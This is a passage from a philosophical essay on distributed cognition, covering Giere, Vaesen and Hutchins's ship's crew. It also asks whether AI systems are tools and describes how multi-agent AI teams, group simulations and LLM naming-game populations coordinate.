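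In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Giere (2004) asks which description of these systems is most useful for studying science, rather than treating the matter as a straightforward question of fact. He recommends thinking of them as hybrids of physical artifacts and ordinary humans. His case for a human centre therefore rests partly on keeping the ordinary meaning of some words.

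### One system or two

Vaesen objects that if only the people in a system have knowledge, as Giere holds, then the system is not a distributed cognitive system. The objection is based on the rule that if one part already performed the function of the whole, the other parts would not be contributing to that function. In a watch, for example, no part keeps time by itself, but each does something else that allows the watch to keep time.

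Vaesen applies this to Hubble. Let Φ be the function of the whole system, which is to produce knowledge. He divides it into four steps:

Φ: φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃ → φ₄

The telescope captures data (φ₁) and transmits it to Earth (φ₂), computers deliver it in a format people can use (φ₃), and somebody converts the data into knowledge (φ₄). On Giere's view, only a human can do the last step. But producing knowledge was supposed to be the function of the whole. If φ₄ is the same function as Φ, the first three steps are not parts of it, and they belong to a separate system:

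(telescope: φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃) → (scientist: φ₄)

Under Giere's assumptions, the telescope supplies data to a scientist, who does the knowing. Giere had set out to replace this traditional picture, in which an individual mind receives data from instruments. Vaesen adds that even if the equipment also did the calculations and wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, under these assumptions there would be no knowledge until a scientist approved the report.

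Vaesen rejects the possible reply that the whole system produces the knowledge even though only the scientist has it. If knowledge is more than correct data, someone has to interpret the data and have reasons to accept it. Giere allows only humans to do that, so only the human can turn the data into knowledge.

Giere (2011), in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, replies that Vaesen has misunderstood the parity principle, which Giere rejects in any case. He denies that a distributed cognitive system must have cognitive states of its own, such as knowledge. He holds that scientific cognition is human centred even though it is not human bound.

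This answers part of the objection. If people and artifacts need not be on a par, a telescope can belong to a cognitive system without knowing anything. But rejecting parity does not affect the argument from functions, which relies only on Giere's premise that people alone produce knowledge and the rule that a part cannot have the same function as the whole.

A better answer is that φ₄ and Φ are different functions. The scientist starts with readable data and ends with knowledge, while the whole system starts with light from a distant galaxy. In mathematical terms, Φ is all four steps applied in order:

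Φ(light) = φ₄(φ₃(φ₂(φ₁(light))))

The last step of a process is not the whole process, even though both end at the same point. If it were, the plotter alone would fix the ship's position, because the plotter draws the last line. Yet Vaesen accepts the ship as a real case of distributed cognition. He could reply that a position on a chart is only a representation, which artifacts can help to produce, while knowledge requires someone to accept that representation for good reasons.

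Even then, whether the result is knowledge depends on more than the scientist. Suppose a faulty detector adds a point of light to an image, and an astronomer reasons carefully from the image to a star that isn't there. The same reasoning would have led to knowledge if the detector had worked. Giere himself requires scientists to know that a result comes from a reliable process, so their reasons for accepting it concern the equipment as well as the image.

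Vaesen anticipates an appeal of this kind. People also depend on sunlight to see and food to think, yet nobody counts either as part of a cognitive system. Under Giere's test for the coal mines, however, the telescope differs from these cases, because the state of the detector affects which conclusion the astronomer reaches, while food keeps the astronomer going whatever the image shows. There is therefore good reason to count the telescope as part of the system.

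The two-system description could still be right, because it can also explain the faulty detector, as bad input from one system to another. Vaesen says that when two descriptions explain something equally well, researchers should keep the traditional one until someone shows what the new one adds. That is sensible advice for a scientist studying how people reason, but a description of the whole chain is more useful for finding where an error entered, because it includes the detector from the start.

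In *Cognición distribuida*, a survey of the debate, Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021) conclude that some of Giere's critics miss the point of his position. But they also reconsider his refusal to extend mental properties to whole systems, and discuss two recent attempts to say when doing so would be reasonable.

In both Giere's account and the two-system picture, the human is the only knower. They differ on whether the telescope is part of the cognitive system. Vaesen treats the human's status as sole knower as conditional on Giere's assumptions, whose consequences he is working out. He notes that one could instead accept parity, in which case artifacts could in principle produce scientific knowledge with no humans involved.

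On Giere's view, the AI agents cannot know which supplier is best, whatever their report contains. The purchasing manager could know, but only with some grounds for thinking that the agents' method is reliable. If the manager approves the report without such grounds, nobody in the system knows which supplier is best.

### Whether a whole crew can be an agent

Giere's restriction would be wrong if a group with its instruments could itself be an agent. Hutchins comes close to saying that it can. According to Blomberg, Hutchins attributes perception, memory, error detection and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) to the navigation team as a whole. Hutchins denied that this language was metaphorical when colleagues asked him.

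Blomberg thinks this claim matters a great deal. Most people would accept that a crew processes information, but if the crew is not an agent, he sees little reason for cognitive science to study the whole crew as a system, since the social sciences already study organisations. He leaves open whether the claim is true, but finds that the usual arguments do not establish it.

One difficulty with saying that the navigation team itself thinks is that we can explain what it does by what its members know and tell each other. The team needs several people to plot the ship's course correctly, but a critic can say that knowledge of the ship's position is in the plotter's head. The philosopher Robert Rupert also argues that a group mind would need mental representations. The marks on a chart have meaning by convention, and may only prompt mental representations in the people who read them.

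Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might count as a kind of agent if it computed with representations that were not representations for any of its members. It would then be hard to explain the group's behaviour by listing what each member thought. This condition is difficult to meet on the Palau, because somebody reads or hears nearly every bearing. Errors in the plotted position can usually be explained by what a particular person saw, heard or wrote.

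The manager's group of AI agents might meet the condition more easily, since no person reads most of the notes the agents exchange. But if the agents count as members that can read the notes, the condition fails again. Giere's examples don't help much in deciding whether they count, because detectors and desktop calculators do not choose their next steps, as AI agents do. Still, choosing steps towards a goal someone else has set may fall well short of having beliefs and intentions.

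### Four senses of "centre"

These authors' arguments concern at least three possible centres, though none of them lists them. A centre of information flow is the part that the most information passes through. A centre of assembly is whoever or whatever brings the parts together and decides how to connect them. If only some parts have beliefs, knowledge and intentions, those parts are the centre of agency. Anyone who wants to steer a system also needs to find its centre of control, the part whose decisions can change what the whole system does.

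On the Palau, the person who handles the most messages and the person who most affects the ship's course can be different people. The recorder is the centre of information flow if we count messages, but mostly passes on what others have chosen or measured. If a second sailor took over half the telephone calls, the recorder would handle far fewer messages and the ship could stay on the same course.

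An incident in Hutchins's book shows how someone can set up part of a system and then be involved in little of its communication. Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, describes Chief Richards telling a sailor named Smith to watch the depth gauge and report when the water was less than 20 fathoms (120 feet) deep. Hutchins compares Smith to a background program that waits for a condition and then sends a signal. Richards's order added a component to the team and set the condition that would trigger it. The two men didn't need to communicate again until the water became that shallow.

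Richards assembled only a small part of the system. The Navy decided the ranks and the usual division of work, and the crew worked out its own replacement for the gyrocompass. Toon also argues that studying the crew at work cannot explain why it represents the world as it does. Traditional Micronesian navigators, by contrast, imagine their canoe as stationary while the sea moves past it, and measure progress by the changing direction of a reference island. Hutchins had to turn to the history of charts to explain the Western method. Much of the system on the Palau was therefore assembled long before the voyage, and nobody on board could change it in time to matter.

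Agency is more widely spread. On Giere's view, every member of the crew is an agent, though they know different things. Smith may know the depth and a bearing taker may know one bearing, but neither needs to know where the ship is. The plotter and perhaps one or two others know its position. Calling the system human centred in this sense does not single out one human.

The captain has the most control. Giere notes that even the navigator answers to the ship's pilot and captain. An order to turn changes where the ship goes, which landmarks the crew can see and every bearing they take afterwards. Yet the officer directing the ship took part in only one of the messages counted. Someone can therefore control a system while handling very little of its information, provided the right people receive the orders and carry them out.

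Blomberg points out that in the systems these researchers usually study, often no one person is clearly in control. Even a ship's captain cannot control every result. The captain could not fix the broken gyrocompass by giving an order, but could decide whether to slow down or turn while the crew reorganized itself.

All four centres on the Palau consisted of people with their instruments, so using the word "centre" loosely did little harm. In the manager's case, some of the centres may not be human. Most messages pass among the AI agents, and one of them decides how to divide the work. The manager may still be the only part of the system that knows or intends anything, which would fit Giere's view, but that alone would not give the manager control over the result.

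Control can also depend on information from elsewhere in the system. The captain chooses the course partly from the position the plotter reports. If the plotter marks the ship half a mile from its true position, the captain may give a sensible order that takes it into shallow water, and the crew will carry it out. The captain has control in the sense of steering the system, but in the other sense of "manipulable", the captain's decision depended on the plotter's mark.

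## What makes something a tool, and whether one AI system qualifies

On the Palau, the captain depended on both the plotter and the chart, but only the plotter could make decisions, such as asking for another bearing when one looked wrong. The chart changed only when somebody drew on it. People who call an AI system a tool are grouping it with the chart. If they are right, its user keeps control in much the way a navigator does. Their claim is easiest to examine with one AI system and one user, before considering several systems that pass messages to one another.

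### Five tests

By the short definition, a tool is an artifact that serves its user's purpose and responds dependably to handling. Writers on artifacts, interfaces and automation supply enough detail to turn this definition into five tests, though none of them proposes the five as a set.

For something to be a tool, the purpose it serves has to be the user's. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) quotes the computing researcher Advait Sarkar's observation that nobody talks about "carpenter-hammer collaboration". Unlike a hammer, collaborators have some say in what they are trying to achieve.

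A tool does nothing until someone uses it. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) makes this point about the abacus, which cannot add two numbers by itself and is "merely decorative" for someone who has forgotten how to move the beads.

A tool responds dependably when someone uses it. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) summarises what the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called direct manipulation, in which objects on a screen stay visible, the user's actions are quick and reversible, and the results appear step by step. Someone who drags a file into the wrong folder sees it land there and can drag it back. Clark and Chalmers set similar conditions for Otto's notebook. It had to be reliable and within reach, and Otto had to trust it.

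The user can tell when the tool has failed. Elmqvist and colleagues also describe Donald Norman's two gulfs. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the action that would achieve it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between seeing what the system displays and knowing whether the person got what they wanted. With a calculator, the gulf of evaluation is narrow. If the answer to 456 × 789 does not end in 4, something is wrong, because 6 × 9 is 54.

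Finally, the user can put the tool down and still pursue their purpose. Following Moore (1997), Guest distinguishes tools, which individuals or small groups make for particular occasions, from technology, which comes from large systems of production and distribution that "gain their own momentum". Someone can give up a home-made tool without much trouble, but giving up the telephone means losing touch with people who still rely on it.

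### Five artifacts

Here are the results for a nautical chart, a pocket calculator, an aircraft's autopilot, a chatbot, and a single AI agent that searches for suppliers and writes a report.

| | Purpose is the user's | Does nothing until used | Responds dependably | User can tell when it has failed | User can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | With difficulty |
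| Pocket calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user knows arithmetic |
| Autopilot | Yes | Only until engaged | Yes, within its limits | If the instruments show it | Yes, if the pilot is in practice |
| Chatbot | Usually | Yes | Partly | Depends on the task | Depends on the user's skill |
| AI agent | The goal, but not every step | Only until started | Partly, and less over many steps | Depends on the task and the record | Depends on skill and time |

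The chart raises doubts that have nothing to do with AI. If a chart-maker puts a water tower in the wrong place, the three position lines will probably not meet and the plotter will notice, but the plotter has no such way to notice that a rock is missing from the chart. The Palau's crew also could not easily do without a chart. Near land it could navigate by eyesight and depth soundings, but more slowly and with more risk. The fifth test can therefore require only that people have a workable alternative to the artifact, not that they manage equally well without it.

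For the calculator, the answer depends on who is using it. Guest describes a child who can read numbers and press the buttons but has not learned to add, and so can get correct sums only from the calculator. An adult who already knows arithmetic gets the same sums faster than by hand and loses little, except perhaps some skill at long division.

An autopilot holds the heading and altitude that the crew chooses, so the crew sets its purpose. But once a pilot engages it, it keeps moving the controls without further orders. It counts as a tool only if the second test allows an artifact to keep working after a person starts it, as long as that person can also stop it.

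Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. It relied on a single sensor, and its designers believed that it could not fail. The manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override. They had not started the system, would struggle to recognise when it went wrong, and did not know how to stop it. A page in the manual and an hour in a simulator might have helped them recognise a failure and stop the system, without any change to the software.

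Pilots also need to keep their skills. Guest quotes Ponomareva's warning about cosmonauts who only watch an automatic system work. If they lose the ability to do the job themselves, they are unlikely to choose and carry out the right procedure when the equipment fails.

A chatbot waits for each message, so it passes the second test more clearly than an autopilot, but its responses are less dependable. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) explains that the underlying model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and a program then picks one of the likelier ones. The same question can therefore produce different answers. A user who asks for a shorter answer usually gets one, but can't be sure which facts it will leave out.

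A chatbot passes the fourth test when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Guest thinks it is never clear whether a chatbot's results match what the user wanted, but that is too strong. A user who asks for the factors of 391 and gets 17 and 23 can check the answer by multiplying them. Checking whether a supplier will deliver by March is harder, because the user may have to ring the supplier, and then the chatbot has saved little work.

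With an agent, the user sets the goal but not all the steps, and mistakes can accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps, each with a 0.99 probability of going as the user would want. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, the probability that all 60 go right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. An agent that checks its own work can do better, and many slips are harmless. But the user can't always undo a step, such as an order the agent has placed. The user can read an agent's report, but to judge the search behind it, they need a record of the steps and time to review it.

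In most of the doubtful cases, whether an AI system counts as a tool depends as much on the user and the task as on the system. A chatbot may be a tool for a translator who knows both languages but not for a traveller who knows only one.

### The case for calling AI a tool

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it before the computer acts, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, the human loses some control with each increase in automation.

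Shneiderman rejects the trade-off between human control and automation and measures the two separately. A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with little automation, while an airbag is highly automated and leaves no time for control. A camera can have both, since it can set the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for both in most complex work. McCarthy quotes a summary of the user's role in such a system: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". A satellite navigation device works roughly like this, since the driver looks at several routes, picks one, and can leave it at the next junction.

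The camera example shows that automation and human control can increase together, but it does not show that they do in an AI agent. According to McCarthy, critics say the usual examples, such as cameras, navigation devices and surgical robots, are too simple to settle the matter. Shneiderman himself placed complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier in 2020. His scheme also allows for failures. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that buy and sell too fast for any trader to intervene, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats high automation with low human control as a source of risk. Shneiderman's argument gives designers a goal but does not establish whether a particular AI system has reached it.

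Guest keeps the human at the centre by defining AI as a relation in which an artifact appears to do some human cognitive labour. Even an alarm clock fits this definition, because it does the work of the knocker-uppers who used to wake workers. Guest distinguishes these relations by their effect on people's abilities. An abacus enhances them, and an alarm clock replaces some work without much harm. She thinks chatbots, image generators and language models that write essays displace human abilities and leave people less skilled.

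Guest's argument supports placing humans at the centre, but not calling a chatbot a "tool". She contrasts chatbots with a saw, whose user does much of the cutting. The people she places at the centre include programmers, people whose writing went into the training data, and low-paid workers who refine a chatbot's output. The chatbot depends on all of them, but most have no say in the answer a particular user gets, so people can be indispensable to a system without being its centre of control.

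Guest also compares automation to a road, which does not become magical by getting longer. She adds that she can manage her own route to work because she picked it, while somebody else would find it nearly impossible to guess. When an AI agent picks the route, its user is in the same position as someone trying to guess Guest's.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, rather than with intelligent agents. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A model condenses text in a similar way, so a person who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four researchers, writing as CRS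 (2025), calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". He and Henry Farrell repeat in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Something that is not an agent may still not be a tool. A market or a bureaucracy is not something one person can start and stop using at will. Similarly, an applicant who writes her own letter still competes with people who had a model write theirs, and employers may come to expect the polish of machine-written letters. On the fifth test, the cultural-technology view therefore counts against the word "tool" as much as for it. The view also concerns the model more than what people build with it. An agent that searches, reads the results and searches again may be built on a cultural technology and still take steps that its user did not choose.

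### The case against

In *Why all CSL is CL*, written well before today's chatbots, Shaffer and Clinton argue that computers in education "act independently in ways that traditional tools do not", because a computer can carry out a procedure without a person taking part. A simulation can work through ideas that a written page only stores, and produce results that nobody had written down. They conclude that people think with computers rather than use them.

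They then go further, in what they call a thought experiment, and treat people and artifacts as equal participants in action. The idea comes from Bruno Latour, who gives the example of a fence that keeps sheep together while the person who put it up reads a book. But if a fence takes part in action as fully as a person does, so does a hammer, and nothing is a mere tool, so the idea doesn't help us decide whether a chatbot differs from a chart. The point about carrying out procedures does separate computers from charts, but it also groups pocket calculators with computers, and a calculator passes all five tests when used by anyone who knows arithmetic.

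Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo raise a more specific objection about where the user's purpose comes from. They imagine a conference speaker who wants to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is too something, but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as the word they needed. Generative AI could increasingly offer such suggestions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo develop the idea of "midtention", a term from a 2024 article by Barandiaran and Almendros, for cases in which a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author.

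A carpenter who picks up a saw already wants a shorter plank, but a program that supplies words while a writer is still working out what to say may help shape the purpose it serves. Writers may accept a suggestion because they were about to write the same thing, or out of trust, laziness or fear that their own version would be worse.

Another of their examples is a smart racket that uses a prediction to adjust a player's movements during play. The player still feels no interruption, and the racket seems to respond perfectly. A feeling of smooth control is therefore weak evidence that an artifact passes the third test.

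Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the output of generative systems "purpose-structured" because the systems learned from things people made for a purpose. They do not think the systems have purposes of their own. For example, a system trained on traffic data might lay out sensible road signs without wanting fewer crashes.

They also limit their objection by counting a typed request and a finished answer as conversation, because the two sides exchange whole texts or paragraphs. Midtention requires a finer exchange, down to single words, notes or movements, and in 2025 they thought it only partly existed, for instance among programmers who rely heavily on code completion. The objection applies better to people using a program that finishes their sentences than to the purchasing manager, who sends one request and reads one report.

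Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) falls between the two camps. He writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that take in non-biological resources. On this view, an AI system may be part of the thinker, rather than another party to the work or an outside object. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes, Clark says the outside information must be properly integrated with what the brain knows. He expects people to extend their minds this way routinely with more personalised AI.

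As a notebook or chatbot becomes a better extension of someone's mind, though, it could become a worse tool by two of the tests. The more fully it becomes part of that person's thinking, the less likely they are to check it or manage without it. Otto, for example, consults his notebook without checking it and can't find the museum without it.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

If we drop the word "tool", some of the dispute disappears and we can see what people still disagree about. Guest could accept that a computer carries out procedures while nobody is watching, and Shaffer and Clinton could accept that people built it and started it.

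McCarthy describes a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues in which chemists and an AI system tried to identify compounds with certain properties. The chemists were correct about 66% of the time and the system about 72%. When the chemists used their intuition to guide which data the system gathered, accuracy rose to about 76%. These results are consistent with calling the system a tool, a teammate or half of a joint system.

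Word choice can still affect what people measure. According to *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, readers will judge work on "joint cognition" by coordination and recovery from errors, and will expect work on "hybrid intelligence" to report learning curves and measures of decisions.

Other disagreements would remain even if nobody used the word "tool", because they lead to different expectations about what a user can do. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. If so, the purchasing manager can rely on a chatbot more for standard steel bolts than for a part that only two firms make. Someone who thinks these models reason their way to answers would expect a smaller gap. Asking a chatbot equally hard questions about common and rare parts would test this. An agent might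 do better than a chatbot because it can look up what the model never learned.

The ten-level scale and Shneiderman's scheme also imply different things about control. If checking one step takes 20 seconds, a manager needs 20 minutes to approve all 60 of an agent's steps, perhaps longer than the agent takes to do the work. Approving only the three steps that commit money takes one minute. On the ten-level scale, the manager has then given up control over the other 57 steps. Shneiderman would still expect a well-designed system to let the manager steer the result from a few points. Researchers could test this by having managers change an instruction at one of those points in many runs and comparing the average result with that of runs in which they left it alone.

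If suggestions shape what people mean, it should matter when people see them. An experiment could show some managers suggestions favouring a certain supplier while they write a recommendation, and show others the same suggestions only after they finish a draft, which they may then revise. If the suggestions only help managers express a view they already hold, both groups should recommend that supplier about equally often. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's account suggests that managers who saw the suggestions while writing would choose it more often, and would still regard the choice as their own. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no such experiment.

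Guest's claim about lost skills implies that people who have relied on a chatbot will do worse without one. She cites a 2024 paper by Bastani and colleagues on generative AI and learning. Shneiderman expects well-designed automation to support people's mastery of their work. Researchers could compare these views directly by asking managers who had used the agent for a year to find a supplier by telephone without it, alongside managers who had never had one.

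## How networks of AI components coordinate without a person

A person can start, watch and stop a single AI agent, much as a pilot does with an autopilot. When several agents share a job, someone or something also has to divide the work, pass results along and combine them. People did nearly all of this coordination on the Palau, but models and ordinary software do most of it in a network of AI agents.

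### One task, from request to report

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how one such network operates. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, and Claude Code is its assistant for programmers. The team feature is experimental and off by default.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an app quits after one message instead of staying connected, and the cause is unclear. The programmer types a short request for five agents to investigate different explanations, try to disprove one another's theories, and record any consensus they reach in a shared document.

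The copy of Claude that receives the request becomes the team lead. It starts its teammates, names them, and writes each one's opening prompt. Each teammate is a separate copy of Claude with its own context window, the text a model can process at once. Teammates can read the project's files and standing instructions, but they do not receive the lead's conversation with the programmer. If the programmer told the lead that the fault first appeared on Tuesday, the teammates will not have this information unless the lead passes it on.

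The lead then writes a shared list of tasks. The lead can assign a task to a particular agent, or an agent can take the next free task when it finishes one. The software locks the list while an agent claims a task, so two agents cannot claim the same one. Some tasks have to wait for others, and the software releases them when an agent marks the earlier ones complete.

While they work, any agent can write to any other by name. Each has a mailbox, which is a file on the programmer's computer. For example, an agent that blames a network timeout might send its evidence to one that blames a memory fault. The second agent might then run a test and reply. When a teammate finishes, the software sends its final answer to the lead, which combines the answers and reports to the programmer.

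Most of these acts of coordination have a counterpart in the work of the Palau's crew.

| Act of coordination | On the Palau | In the team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to examine | The plotter chooses landmarks | The lead writes the tasks |
| Deciding who does what | Rank and custom, adjusted by the crew | The lead assigns tasks, or agents claim them |
| Keeping work in step | A sailor announces when to take bearings | Software holds back tasks that depend on others |
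| Passing information on | The recorder, by telephone and by voice | Software delivers messages to mailboxes |
| Keeping a record | The recorder, in the bearing log | Agents, in the task list and shared document |
| Catching mistakes | Anyone who notices an odd number or a large triangle | Agents told to disprove one another, or the programmer |
| Combining results | The plotter, on the chart | The lead |

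Some of this coordination needs no judgment, because the lock on the task list and the delivery of messages work the same way every time. But a model, rather than a sailor, now judges how to divide up the problem and when the work is finished.

An approval step may involve no judgment. In one mode, teammates must submit a plan before they change any files, but the software approves each plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The programmer's usual permission checks still apply to the changes themselves.

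Anthropic also lists ways coordination breaks down. Agents sometimes fail to mark a finished task as complete, which leaves other tasks waiting, and the lead sometimes stops before all the work is done. Anthropic advises the programmer to look for stuck tasks and correct the list, or to tell the lead to keep going. The programmer then does what Hutchins saw sailors do when information stopped moving. But the programmer has to happen to be looking, whereas a plotter notices a missing bearing because the plotter cannot draw the line without it.

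People also coordinate some of the work in advance. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system closer to the purchasing manager's, in which a lead agent plans a search, starts several searching agents, and collects their findings. If the findings leave gaps, the lead agent can start more searching agents. Another agent then matches the claims in the system's report to their sources.

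Early versions divided the work badly. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent explored the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The system also started 50 agents for some simple questions.

Anthropic's engineers dealt with such problems mainly by rewriting the agents' prompts. They told the lead agent to give every other agent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on sources, and clear limits, and to use one agent for simple fact-finding but more than ten for some complex research. The engineers thus shaped how the system would divide up thousands of questions they would never see. But they found that small changes to the lead agent could change the searching agents' behaviour in ways they did not predict.

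### How much passes through the person

An invented example shows what Hutchins's criterion of dense information flow implies for the purchasing manager.

Suppose the manager and the agents exchange 400 messages in all. The manager sends the instruction, receives one question, answers it, and receives the report, which makes 4 messages. The coordinating agent sends or receives 320, including those 4. The other 80 pass directly between the remaining agents.

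Manager's share: 4 ÷ 400 = 1%

Coordinating agent's share: 320 ÷ 400 = 80%

By this count, the coordinating agent is the centre of information flow. The manager's share is small even compared with that of the officer directing the Palau, who took part in one of 13 messages, or about 8%.

As on the Palau, these shares do not show who controls the result. Suppose the agents would recommend a certain supplier in 70 runs out of 100 if they had no restrictions. The manager's one-sentence instruction limits them to suppliers with a safety certificate, which this supplier lacks. If the agents follow it, they will never recommend this supplier, and the outcome will change in those 70 runs.

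But a person with a 1% share may also have little control. The certificate rule works only if it reaches the agents that do the searching. In a team like Anthropic's, if the manager states a rule only in conversation with the lead, the other agents receive it only if the lead repeats it. If the lead changes "only certified suppliers" to "preferably certified suppliers", the agents may recommend the uncertified one, even though the number of messages is the same.

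### What a group does that its members do not

The manager's instruction leaves many decisions to the group, which may make them in ways that are hard to predict from its individual members. Researchers have looked for such effects in simple simulations and, more recently, in groups of language models.

A group can also do better than one agent by doing more work. In Anthropic's internal tests, a group of Claude models outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from extra computing rather than from coordination.

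Hutchins's simulations of groups in *Cognition in the Wild* give better evidence of a group effect. Each member was a small artificial network that weighed evidence and moved towards one of two interpretations of a situation. According to passages from the book reprinted on a blog as *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), the interpretation a network reached alone depended on its internal connections, the evidence it received, and its starting state. Even on its own, each network showed some confirmation bias.

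Hutchins then let the networks influence one another and restarted the group repeatedly, making their communication more persuasive each time. The networks moved faster towards an interpretation, some towards one and some towards the other, and then responded only slightly to new evidence. He concluded that a group mind with very rich communication would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual mind.

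A simplified model, which is not Hutchins's own, shows how this can happen. Let e be the evidence one network receives, from −1 if it all favours interpretation B to 1 if it all favours A. Let m be the average opinion of the other networks on the same scale, and w the weight the network gives to that opinion. The network chooses A if

e + wm > 0

and B if the sum is below zero. Suppose the other networks all hold A, so m = 1, while the evidence favours B, with e = −0.6. If w is 0.3, the sum is −0.3 and the network follows the evidence. If w is 0.9, the sum is 0.3 and the network stays with the others. If w is greater than 1, no evidence can change its choice. Every network in the group could then receive evidence for B and still hold A because the others did.

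Changing who receives messages from whom can help. In *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), another reprint from the book, Hutchins describes a group in which one network has authority and receives input from all the others. The others receive nothing from one another, so in the simplified model m is 0 for them and they follow their own evidence. The network in authority follows the balance of their interpretations and can change its own when that balance shifts.

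If the other networks cannot communicate with the network in authority, the group's decision is that network's own, and the others' interpretations have no effect on it. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which the correct interpretation arose within the group but never reached the person with the authority to act on it.

Anthropic's 2025 research system resembles the arrangement with one authority, since its searching agents reported to a lead and could not coordinate with one another. Agents in the debugging team communicate more with one another, which produced early agreement in the simulations, but the programmer tells them to challenge one another's theories. Anthropic expects a theory that survives this debate to be much more likely to be correct, but gives no measurements. Hutchins's networks were far simpler than language models, so his result is a reason to test that expectation,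 not to reject it.

Later simulations varied how much agents trusted one another. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes 2010 work by Glinton and colleagues in which a few agents received unreliable sensor readings about whether something was true, and the rest received information only from their neighbours. When an agent's confidence passed a threshold, it changed its opinion and informed its neighbours.

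Suppose the threshold is 80%, and an agent that is 79% confident hears "true" from a neighbour whose reports it considers 60% reliable. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, its confidence becomes

(0.79 × 0.60) ÷ (0.79 × 0.60 + 0.21 × 0.40) ≈ 0.85.

The agent has now passed the threshold, so it informs its own neighbours. If many of them are also at 79%, one sensor reading can change the belief of the whole network. The same reading would change almost nothing if the agents were at 50%. In these simulations, beliefs hardly spread when trust was very low, and large cascades became frequent when it was very high.

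Parachuri and colleagues added simulated humans, whom the other agents trusted more but who updated their beliefs less often. Adding a few helped beliefs spread, but adding more hindered it. The result depends on the researchers' assumptions about people, but it shows that someone who rarely speaks can still have a large effect on a network whose agents trust them.

### Conventions among language models

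*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) looks for group effects in language models. It uses the naming game, in which a program repeatedly picks two agents at random and each chooses a name from a list, here ten letters of the alphabet. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't.

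Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. Even so, groups of 24 copies of the same model settled on a single letter. Three of the four models tested did so by round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas each should have won about equally often if the agents had no preferences. The order of the list could not explain this, because the researchers shuffled it for every agent in every game. Two of the models favoured certain letters in their first game, but the other two, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant preference.

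To find out where the bias came from, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. With no previous games in its memory, the model Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. Its choices were still balanced overall after one game, but not after two.

An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, these figures would have been equal. The average chance of choosing M, over the eight likeliest memories of two games, was

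(0.549 + 0.848 + 1.000 + 0.004 + 0.936 + 0.159 + 0.999 + 0.011) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.563.

The agents therefore met M more often, succeeded with it more often, and repeated it, until M usually won.

The researchers describe this as a bias that can emerge in a group of unbiased individuals. But the figures for Llama 3.1 show how a single agent responds to different memories, so the cause is partly in the individual. Testing an agent's first choice doesn't reveal this bias because the agent has no memories yet. In the experiment, those memories come from the group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) even simulates groups without running the language models, using recorded probabilities for each choice given each memory.

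Someone could therefore predict the group's bias by testing one agent with every possible memory, at least in a very small game. With two letters, each player has two choices, so a game has four possible outcomes and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five games. With ten letters, a game has 100 possible outcomes, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible memories. The messages between the purchasing manager's agents can vary far more than that.

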